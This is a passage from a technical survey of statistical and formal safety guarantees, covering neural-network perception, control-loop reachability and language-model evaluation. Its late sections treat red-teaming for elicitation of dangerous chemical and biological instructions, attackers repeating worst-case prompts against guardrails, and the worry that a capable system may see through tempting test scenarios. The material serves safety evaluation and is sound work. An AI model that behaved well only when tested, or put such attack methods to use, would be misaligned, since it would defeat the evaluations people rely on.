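In the traffic-sign example, 34 of the 3,000 calibration images were errors, or 1.1%. Suppose winter changes the shares of the three leaves from 67%, 27% and 7% to 40%, 40% and 20%. If the error rate inside each leaf stays the same, the failure rate in use becomes

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%.

The failure rate has more than doubled without any change to the network. Using the upper limits instead of the observed rates gives a sum of 3.7%.

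This calculation is the simplest form of reweighting. More generally, a tester can weight each test result by the ratio of its input's new probability to its old one, here 0.6 for the first leaf, 1.5 for the second and 3 for the third. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it makes the estimate depend more heavily on a few tests. The 200 blurred images now account for two-thirds of the estimated failures. Reweighting also cannot correct for conditions absent from the tests, such as winter snow if no calibration image contained any.

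The developers can also use the leaves to change what the system does. If it refuses to answer on blurred images, it will refuse one image in five in winter, and its error rate on the rest will be 0.84%/0.8, or 1.05%.

Reweighting works only if someone notices the shift. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the profile continuously from incoming data, with a detector for sudden changes. They would also redo the division into cells when new labelled data shows that points with different labels lie closer together than before. Monitoring the share of images in each leaf takes little effort, because the wrapper already computes the quality factors. Among 100 winter images, about 20 would be blurred, compared with about 7 under the old profile. But a rise in the error rate inside a leaf shows up only when somebody labels new images.

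Other monitors use the activity of neurons inside the network. *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks*, from the Munich research institute fortiss, records which neurons are active for each training input. In operation, it checks whether the current pattern occurred in training. A new pattern suggests that the input is unfamiliar, but not necessarily that the answer is wrong, so this monitor is closer to a scope check than to an error estimate. Before training, the toolbox also measures how many combinations of operating conditions the data cover.

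When error rates inside the groups change or new conditions appear, only new labelled tests can restore the estimate, and the operational profile shows where to collect them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testing methods which ignore the profile are likely to spend their test budget on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in operation. This helps developers decide what to fix, but a search for failures does not give a failure rate.

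### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 accepts

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods for neural networks. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The standard treats the two kinds of analysis as complementary. It allows three results for a formal analysis, which match a verifier's three verdicts.

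For classifiers, the standard recommends a stability criterion, which establishes whether a decision stays the same for every input in a stated domain. Passing on a set of examples, such as a validation set, is not enough. Under this wording, a "holds" verdict from α,β-CROWN could meet the criterion. Results from PROVERO and NNV's conformal mode could not meet it because both methods allow a small share of inputs to fail. Those results would count as statistical demonstration, as would the failure rates from the cell model.

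ISO/IEC also warns that a proof of local robustness covers only inputs near one test input, not the others in the data set. Global properties cover all possible inputs, but they are harder to state when individual input variables have no meaning of their own, as with pixels. They are easier to state for a collision-avoidance network, because its inputs are physical quantities with known valid ranges.

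The standard's concept of a domain is similar to a wrapper's quality factors and scope check. A domain must have clearly defined attributes, and the training data should represent the data expected in use. In a face recognition example, the attributes include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a limit on how much of the face may be hidden. These attributes define which inputs belong to the domain, while an operational profile also includes how often each input occurs.

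### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI-based systems. Software standards such as DO-178 assume that engineers build a system from written requirements, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this difference makes the existing standards insufficient.

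EASA bases its work on Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. EASA describes the document as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. The challenges it addresses include the particular sources of uncertainty in machine learning, the completeness and representativeness of training and verification data, and robustness without unintended behaviour. EASA expected to complete the list of acceptable methods from research projects, certification projects and industry standards. EASA can already apply the material to a single aircraft project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

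One of those research projects, MLEAP, concentrated on whether the data represent the operating conditions, a question the cell model leaves open. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* offers a grid for selecting methods to check whether data are complete and representative, and to handle unusual cases.

On 10 November 2025, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal is generic and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to adapt it to the rules of each area of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds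 reinforcement learning and symbolic AI and explores more autonomous systems.

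## Combining statistics on perception with formal analysis of a control loop

The failure rates in the previous section describe a network's individual outputs. A vehicle acts on these outputs many times a second, and each action changes what its camera sees next. A series of small errors in the same direction can push a car off the road, even if one error alone would do no harm. To determine whether the vehicle is safe, an engineer therefore has to analyse the whole loop of camera, network, controller and vehicle.

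A verifier can analyse the vehicle from its equations of motion and the controller from its code. But nobody has a formula for the image that a real camera will record at a given position, so no verifier can bound the perception network's error on all real images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) uses statistics for the perception network and formal analysis for the rest.

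### A loop with one unknown

They describe the loop with four equations, in which k counts the time steps:

- The camera records an image, zₖ = p(xₖ).
- The network estimates something from it, yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ.
- The controller chooses an action, uₖ = h(yₖ).
- The vehicle moves, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, g(x) is the quantity the network should estimate, and v is the network's error. The engineer knows f and h but not p. Since p affects the controller only through v, a bound on v is enough for a reachability tool to compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in.

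Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, the perception system estimates this distance as x + v, where v is the error, and the controller moves the car back by half the estimate at each step. The new distance is x − (x + v)/2 = (x − v)/2. If the car is at most r metres from the centre and the error is at most b metres in either direction, the next distance is at most (r + b)/2. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre, with errors of up to 0.4 metres, is within 0.7 metres after one step and 0.55 metres after two.

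### Carrying the probability over many steps

Conformal prediction can supply the bound b from recorded errors, but the bound holds only with some probability, and the car is safe only if it holds at every step. If it holds with probability 0.999 at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one failure is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the union bound guarantees only a 0.9 probability that b holds for the whole run. If errors were independent, the probability would be almost the same, 0.905. In practice errors tend to cluster, because glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. The true probability could then be close to 0.999, but the per-step guarantees are not enough to prove it.

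A bound on whole runs avoids the loss, just as a single score did for a network's thousands of outputs. The score of a recorded run is its largest error at any step, so the conformal threshold for 95% coverage applies to all the steps of a new run together. Successive images depend on each other, so single steps do not meet the conditions for conformal prediction, but whole runs do if each starts independently from the same distribution. A 95% guarantee for a whole run requires at least 19 recorded runs, compared with at least 1,999 if it is built from 100 separate guarantees of 99.95%.

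However, when errors grow with time, using the single largest error makes the bound for early steps too loose, because the late steps determine it. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, multiply each step's error by a weight before taking the maximum, and use separate runs to choose the weights that make the threshold as small as possible. They tested this on predicted pedestrian paths over 20 steps and fighter jet altitudes over 25. With a target of 95%, the weighted score covered 95.6% and 95.3% of runs respectively, while the union bound over steps covered 99.5% and 99.3%, so its regions were larger than necessary.

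### Why one bound for all states is too loose

Perception errors often depend more on the vehicle's position and speed than on how much time has passed. For example, images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner's beams may reflect badly near a corner. A single error bound has to allow for the worst of these conditions even when the vehicle is not in them.

In the lane example, suppose errors reach 0.4 metres only when the car is more than 0.5 metres from the centre, and stay below 0.1 metres when it is closer. The table shows the largest distance from the centre that the analysis cannot rule out.

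| Step | One bound for all states | Separate bounds for near and far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.70 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 | 0.55 m | 0.55 m |
| 3 | 0.48 m | 0.48 m |
| 4 | 0.44 m | 0.29 m |
| 5 | 0.42 m | 0.19 m |
| 6 | 0.41 m | 0.15 m |

After step 3 the car is certainly in the region with small errors, and the separate bounds account for this. With one bound the computed distance never falls below 0.4 metres, so the analysis would fail to verify a requirement to be within 0.2 metres by step 5, even though the car meets it.

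Geng and colleagues compute such bounds as follows:

1. Divide the states into M boxes and give each box i a share αᵢ of the total failure probability α.
2. For each recorded run, find the largest error that occurred while the vehicle was in box i.
3. Use the conformal threshold of these values, at coverage 1 − αᵢ, as the error bound for box i.

By the union bound, a new run's errors stay within the bounds of all the boxes it passes through with probability at least 1 − α. The union bound now sums over boxes instead of time steps, so a 90-step run with seven boxes has seven terms. Using more boxes still gives each one a smaller share of α, which raises the rank of its threshold. With 1,500 recorded runs and α = 5% split equally among seven boxes, the threshold for a box that every run visits is the 1,491st smallest value, compared with the 1,426th for a single box.

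A genetic algorithm chooses where to put the boundaries. It keeps the better half of 1,000 candidate divisions, combines and randomly alters them to replace the rest, and repeats this 100 times. The best division has the smallest weighted sum of error bounds over the recorded states. Boxes the vehicle visits often get more weight, as do early steps, because an early error widens all later sets. The algorithm can also set the shares αᵢ. Giving a larger share to a box with a few very large errors can lower its bound considerably while raising the other boxes' bounds only slightly. The thresholds come from separate runs.

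### From error bounds to reachable sets

The reachability tool, Verisig, then treats the bounds as certain. At every step it widens the network's estimate by the bound for the current box and computes the next set of states. The vehicle can leave these sets only if an earlier error exceeded its bound, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs. The reachability analysis therefore adds no failure probability, however many steps it covers.

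When a set crosses the boundary between two boxes, each part has its own error bound, so Verisig has to follow the parts separately. The number of these branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues limit this growth by grouping branches whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclosing each group in one larger set, which saves time but loosens the result.

### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard simulated task in which a weak car, on a track 1.8 units long, must first roll back up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. A neural network reads the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and a small one controls the thrust. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, includes a comparison with a single bound. For this comparison, the group computed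 90 steps at a 95% guarantee, splitting the starting positions into 200 small intervals and analysing them in parallel.

| Error bounds | Widest reachable set | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step, weighted | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal boxes | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Three optimised boxes | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven optimised boxes | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

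With a single bound, the analysis could not locate the car to within half the track. Using seven optimised boxes made the widest set eight times narrower, but the analysis took five times as long. The position of the boundaries mattered as much as their number, since five equal boxes gave a wider set (0.520) than four (0.230).

The later paper tunes the time-based method more carefully, which narrows its widest set to 0.177. The sum of the widths over all 90 steps is 4.36 with seven boxes and 5.51 with the best time-based bounds, so the boxes reduce it by about 21%. The boxes took 256 hours and the time-based bounds took 48, apparently in total across the 200 intervals. Letting the algorithm choose the shares αᵢ made almost no difference with seven boxes.

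Geng and colleagues measured coverage as the fraction of 2,000 further runs in which every error stayed within its bound. Coverage was 95.2% for seven boxes with equal shares and ranged from 94.7% to 96.1% across all twelve settings. Five settings fell just below the 95% target, but by no more than one would expect by chance from samples of this size.

The narrow sets have a weaker guarantee than the tables suggest. They cover starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, but the 95% is an average over recorded runs that started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. If all the failures came from the middle fifth of that range, coverage there would be only 75%. Waite and colleagues also plot sets for the whole range, and the 95% does apply to those. They gave the controller the car's exact speed, so the statistics cover only its position.

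### The racing car

The second test is a one-tenth-scale model racing car taking a corner in a corridor. A network and a filter estimate its heading and distance from a planned path using 21 laser measurements, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues divided the floor into nine boxes and showed with 95% probability that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps (five seconds). The best time-based bounds gave 19.99 centimetres. The total area of the reachable sets was nearly the same, at 2.456 and 2.469 square metres, so the benefit is much smaller than on Mountain Car.

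Coverage was 97.5%, and the paper attributes the excess over the target to the union bound over boxes. The analysis took 212 hours with up to 300 branches at each step. With 100 branches, it proved the same distance from the walls in 109 hours. With 25, it took 49 hours but proved a distance of only 9 centimetres.

The guarantee covers only five seconds, not a whole race. For ten such corners, each with a 95% guarantee, the union bound gives only a 50% guarantee overall. Guaranteeing 95% for all ten would require 99.5% for each. If the 0.5% failure probability allowed per corner were split into nine equal shares, this would take at least 1,799 recorded runs through every box, compared with the 1,000 used to set the bounds here. Each corner would also have to begin from the same distribution of positions as the recordings.

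### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds for new runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues tested the method on blurred Mountain Car images, using a network trained only on images with different contrast. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, but the recorded runs that set the bounds were blurred too. The test therefore shows that the method copes with a poorly trained network, but it doesn't show that the method copes with conditions that change after calibration. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that safety guarantees may fail when other road users or robots behave differently than they did in the calibration data.

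That distribution depends on the controller, which determines which states the vehicle visits. Engineers who change the controller after seeing the reachable sets must record new runs or correct the old threshold. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) corrects the threshold by adding a margin for the most the change could alter a run's score. Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from a different controller to future work.

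The vehicle model f must also be correct. For Mountain Car it is, because the simulator uses the same equations. The racing car's model assumes that its tyres never slip. If they do, the car could leave the computed sets even when every perception error is within its bound, and the 95% figure does not include that risk. Waite and colleagues say their framework can include random disturbances in the motion, though they leave them out for simplicity. Another approach is to fit the model to data and calibrate its prediction error as well, as in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026). This replaces the assumption of a correct model with the assumption that the data represent future runs.

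Calibration also requires the true state at every recorded step, since the error is the difference between the estimated and true states. Simulators provide the true state automatically, but a real car would need a second, more accurate positioning system.

### Joining the parts of a larger system

According to *Science of Safe AI*, statistical guarantees are difficult to use when reasoning about larger systems, especially those that combine AI with ordinary software. Conventional verification uses facts about one component to reason about the next. A proof about a braking system might assume that the distance estimate is accurate to half a metre, but a neural network can only provide that accuracy most of the time.

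Geng and colleagues solve this for a single loop. The formal analysis proves that the vehicle stays within the computed sets if the errors stay within their bounds, and the statistics give the probability that the errors do so. Other components can be added in the same way. If the brakes miss their specification in at most 1% of runs, the union bound lowers the overall guarantee from 95% to 94%. With many such components, the guarantee would soon become too weak to be useful unless each had a very small failure probability, which would take a great deal of data to establish.

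*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz et al., 2025) generalises this to systems with many components. Each component has a contract that states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. The evidence for a contract can be a machine-checked proof, random tests in simulation, or an outside assurance such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool combines the evidence into one probability for the whole system.

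The main example is a car that brakes automatically, using the median of three distance estimates from a radar, a laser and a camera network. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera network has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the network returns. Tests are needed only for the remaining conditions. Suppose these make up 10% of driving. By the zero-failure rule, 2,995 tests of perception in those conditions without a failure show with 95% confidence that it fails at most 0.1% of the time there, and so at most 0.01% of the time overall. The same number of tests spread over all conditions, also without a failure, would show only that it fails at most 0.1% of the time overall.

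Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than they get from testing the whole system with the same amount of computation, both for the braking system and for a drone. If developers retrain the camera network, they need to repeat only the perception tests, because the proof about the controller still holds. ScenicProver also records which evidence supports each guarantee, so an inspector can see that the final probability depends on the sensor makers' specifications and on how often the simulation includes rain.

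## Probabilistic guarantees for language models

A language model takes a text prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Most of the earlier methods do not carry over to language models. Verifiers require numeric ranges for their inputs, and no set of ranges covers all the ways to word a request. Verification is also hard to scale to the billions of weights in a large language model. The zero-failure rule still works because it requires only a way to draw inputs and a count of failures. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on sampling, and the difficulty is deciding what to sample and which samples count as independent.

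### Error bars on benchmarks

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions, and often report only the average score. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population. For n independent questions, of which the model answers a share s right, the standard error is

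SE = √(s(1 − s)/n),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

Many benchmarks break the assumption of independence, for example by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller treats each passage as a cluster and corrects the formula:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s) over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster,

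where sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each pair counts twice, once in each order.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 passages with four questions each, and a model answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly. The uncorrected formula gives a standard error of 2.8% and an interval from 74.5% to 85.5%. Now suppose the model got every question wrong on ten passages and every question right on the other 40. Each passage has 12 ordered pairs of questions. Each pair contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the ten wrong passages and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the other 40. The sum is 96, so the squared standard error rises from 0.0008 to 0.0008 + 96/40,000 = 0.0032.

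| Where the 40 wrong answers fall | Standard error | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
| All four questions on 10 passages | 5.7% | 68.9–91.1% |
| Two questions on each of 20 passages | 3.5% | 73.2–86.8% |
| One question on each of 40 passages | 1.4% | 77.2–82.8% |

In the first row, the 200 questions give an estimate only as precise as 50 independent questions would. In the last row, the correction narrows the interval instead of widening it, because the wrong answers are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

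Miller computed clustered and uncorrected standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the uncorrected one 0.44, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points and the uncorrected one 0.86. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the two were nearly equal.

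Asking each question several times reduces only the part of the error that comes from random answers. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Counting the repeats as separate questions would wrongly treat them as independent, which is the same mistake as ignoring the passages.

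A tester who compares two models on the same questions should compute the difference between their scores on each question. Both models tend to fail the hard questions, and taking the difference cancels out this shared difficulty. Miller mistakenly writes that pairing cuts the variance by a third when the scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the formula in the paper gives a half. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that computes clustered and paired errors directly from the output of common evaluation programs.

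These intervals assume that the average score is approximately normally distributed, which requires many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds this assumption reasonable for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. If a model handles 20 of 20 safety questions properly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, whereas the zero-failure rule allows a failure rate of up to 13.9%. This error matters most for safety tests, which often have few or no failures.

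### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Certification starts with an explicit distribution of prompts, whereas a benchmark score describes performance on a particular set of questions. *Lumos* (2025) calls a claim about a model's behavior over such a distribution a probabilistic specification, for example that the probability of a safe response to prompts from a "harm-eliciting" distribution is at least 0.99.

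The evaluator can write a program that generates prompts, for example by randomly picking one of 200 harmful requests, one of 50 disguises and one of 30 opening sentences, which makes 300,000 possible prompts. The evaluator then draws N prompts independently, runs the model once on each, counts the safe answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, the method *Lumos* attributes to earlier certifiers of language models. Supporting the 0.99 claim at 95% confidence takes 299 prompts if every answer is safe, 473 if one is unsafe and 628 if two are. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model.

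Each test randomly draws a prompt and then an answer. A failure rate of 1% could mean that one prompt in 100 always produces an unsafe answer, or that every prompt does so 1% of the time. The certificate is the same in both cases, provided each test uses a new prompt. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts, runs each 30 times and gets 3,000 safe answers. If these were independent tests, the zero-failure rule would limit the failure rate to 0.1%. However, if one prompt in 100 always fails, a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the failing ones.

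Another weakness, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), is that the lower end of the interval is always zero when the sample contains no harmful answers.

The same interval can certify a guardrail, a model that screens prompts and blocks attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the upper end of the interval as a limit on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses. Two misses in 200 held-out attacks give a limit of 3.1% at 95% confidence. Developers who try ten versions of the guardrail's instructions on the same 200 attacks and keep the best one need a higher confidence level. At 99.5%, the limit for two misses rises to 4.6%. The paper explicitly assumes that the held-out attacks are independent draws from the distribution to which the limit applies.

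### Bounds without sampling error for one prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each token it might produce next, so the probability of an entire answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) uses this to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's output meets a constraint. It tightens these bounds as PV does, but works through possible answers instead of boxes of inputs.

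In the paper's example, the model writes a computer command. BEAVER finds that `ls -la` (probability 0.30), `ls` (0.18) and `echo ~` (0.10) all satisfy the constraint, which raises the lower bound to 0.30, then 0.48, then 0.58. The upper bound stays at 1 because none of the answers checked so far breaks the constraint. The bounds are valid after every step, with no error probability δ, and the paper proves that it is best to take the most probable candidate first.

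These bounds work best when a few short answers have most of the probability. If every token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and millions of other wordings may be about as likely. The bounds also cover only the randomness in choosing an answer for a given prompt. To make a claim about many prompts, the evaluator still has to sample the prompts or list them all.

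### Forecasting rare behaviours

A test with a few thousand prompts can miss a behaviour that appears when a company serves billions. The zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion tests without a failure to bound the failure rate below one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test, without a guarantee.

They assign each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is a more informative measure than a single pass or fail, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts still gets a nonzero value. The highest elicitation probability among n prompts typically rises with n, and the forecast depends on how fast. The method has four steps:

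1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the smaller shares that correspond to more prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which PT-LiRPA also uses. For many distributions, the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale. If, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives the top 1% of prompts a probability of at least 0.01% and the top 0.1% a probability of at least 0.1%, then each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by 3/4.

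| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A related forecast is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each prompt runs once. This can be high even if each prompt's own risk is low. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, it is about 63%.

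Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this takes only a single run of the network. This measure misses other wordings.

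The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 prompts and the forecast covered 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Most of the true values were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but the method gives no interval to show which forecasts are unreliable. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using ten data points makes the forecasts sensitive to the choice of test prompts.

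A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would elicit the behaviour in more than half of its answers. No forecast was checked against billions of prompts, because generating that many would be prohibitively expensive. The largest extrapolation tested was to about a thousand times as many prompts.

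### The matching sampling principle

Multi-level splitting, covered earlier, reaches rare failures by moving inputs in small steps. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to avoid sampling the network's behaviour by calculating its average output from the weights. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the possible gain. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

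Their matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how generally this can work. For every network architecture, it posits an estimator, and for every choice of weights, a short explanation of the network's structure. Given the explanation, the estimator must meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than running the network on N random inputs.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling N inputs.
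- It is mechanistic, meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The third condition has no formal definition yet. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network returns 1 on half of all inputs, and the network then returns 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would put the fraction at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would stay near one half until someone gave a structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. The full version of the principle requires accuracy on a randomly chosen question about the network, so that an explanation cannot simply state the answer.

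By November 2025, Neyman and colleagues had an algorithm that matched sampling on a simpler problem, estimating the probability that a random point lies on the right side of each of a set of random planes. They also had experiments and a proof sketch for fully connected networks with random weights, and partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the second layer of weights.

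Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed the work on random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In the two-input example, if both inputs are independent standard normal variables, their sum is normal with variance 2, and the average of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.564. Sampling 10,000 inputs would typically give an error of about 0.008. Deeper layers are harder because the ReLU's output is not normal, so the paper's algorithm tracks cumulants, which describe a distribution's mean, variances, covariances and departures from a normal shape. It updates them layer by layer without running any inputs through the network.

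Wu and colleagues tested their method on random networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times smaller squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The current code also spends most of its running time on side calculations that are barely reflected in the operation count.

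The method does especially well on rare events. Replacing the last ReLU with a step function that returns 1 above a limit and 0 below it makes the average output equal to the probability of exceeding that limit. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method kept the relative error below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. Sampling with the same computation would almost always estimate these probabilities as zero.

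A contest that the centre runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, suggests how much depth matters. The first phase used random networks 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the second-phase networks half as deep and four times as wide to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions for that phase close on 17 October 2026.

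None of these guarantees yet applies to language models. Wu and colleagues' guarantees cover random weights, and training gives weights a structure that the estimator would have to account for. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record this structure as it forms during training, but concedes that the researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

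### Whose prompts the guarantee covers

A better estimator would still need a distribution of prompts. According to the same essay, analyzing a model cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework or relationships, so someone has to measure those frequencies. If an evaluator chooses the distribution instead, it may resemble neither what users ask nor what an attacker tries.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) directly tests what happens when the questions change. Small language models stated their confidence in each answer and passed the question on when that confidence fell below a threshold. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate at or below 20% among the questions the models answered. The researchers set them on ARC, a set of science questions, and then applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite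 common misconceptions.

| Model | TruthfulQA questions answered | Error rate among answers (limit 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |

All five models exceeded the limit. Temperature scaling lowered Gemma3-12B's error rate to 20.9%, close to the limit, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions. Gemma3-4B answered none, and the other three models hardly changed. Certifying thresholds instead on the same kind of questions as the test, using Clopper–Pearson bounds, kept error rates between 8% and 14%. But only three combinations of model and question set received a certificate, and none did when the limit was 10%. The Clopper–Pearson calculation worked as intended, so the failures in the table came from certifying thresholds on a different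 kind of question from those in the test.

For ordinary users, the remedy is again to test on the operational profile. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. They did not test how accurate forecasts remain when the prompts change, and they note that users may use a model for new purposes as its abilities grow.

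Attackers are a harder problem because they do not draw prompts at random. In the forecasting example, the worst of 100,000 prompts elicits the behaviour 2.1% of the time. An attacker who finds that prompt and repeats it 34 times has about an even chance of success, even if the average rate over all prompts is close to zero. Searching before release can find such prompts, but Jones and colleagues note that it can also miss them or turn up failures too rare to matter in use. AIcrowd adds that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to be fooled by test scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, in which case even a large sample of clean results would be misleading.

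Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee against an attacker for one prompt at a time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a detector of harmful prompts. Another model rewrites many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and the share of rewritten copies that the detector flags determines how much an attacker could edit the prompt, or add to its end, without escaping detection. This required a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt's guarantee separately, not to all 50 together.
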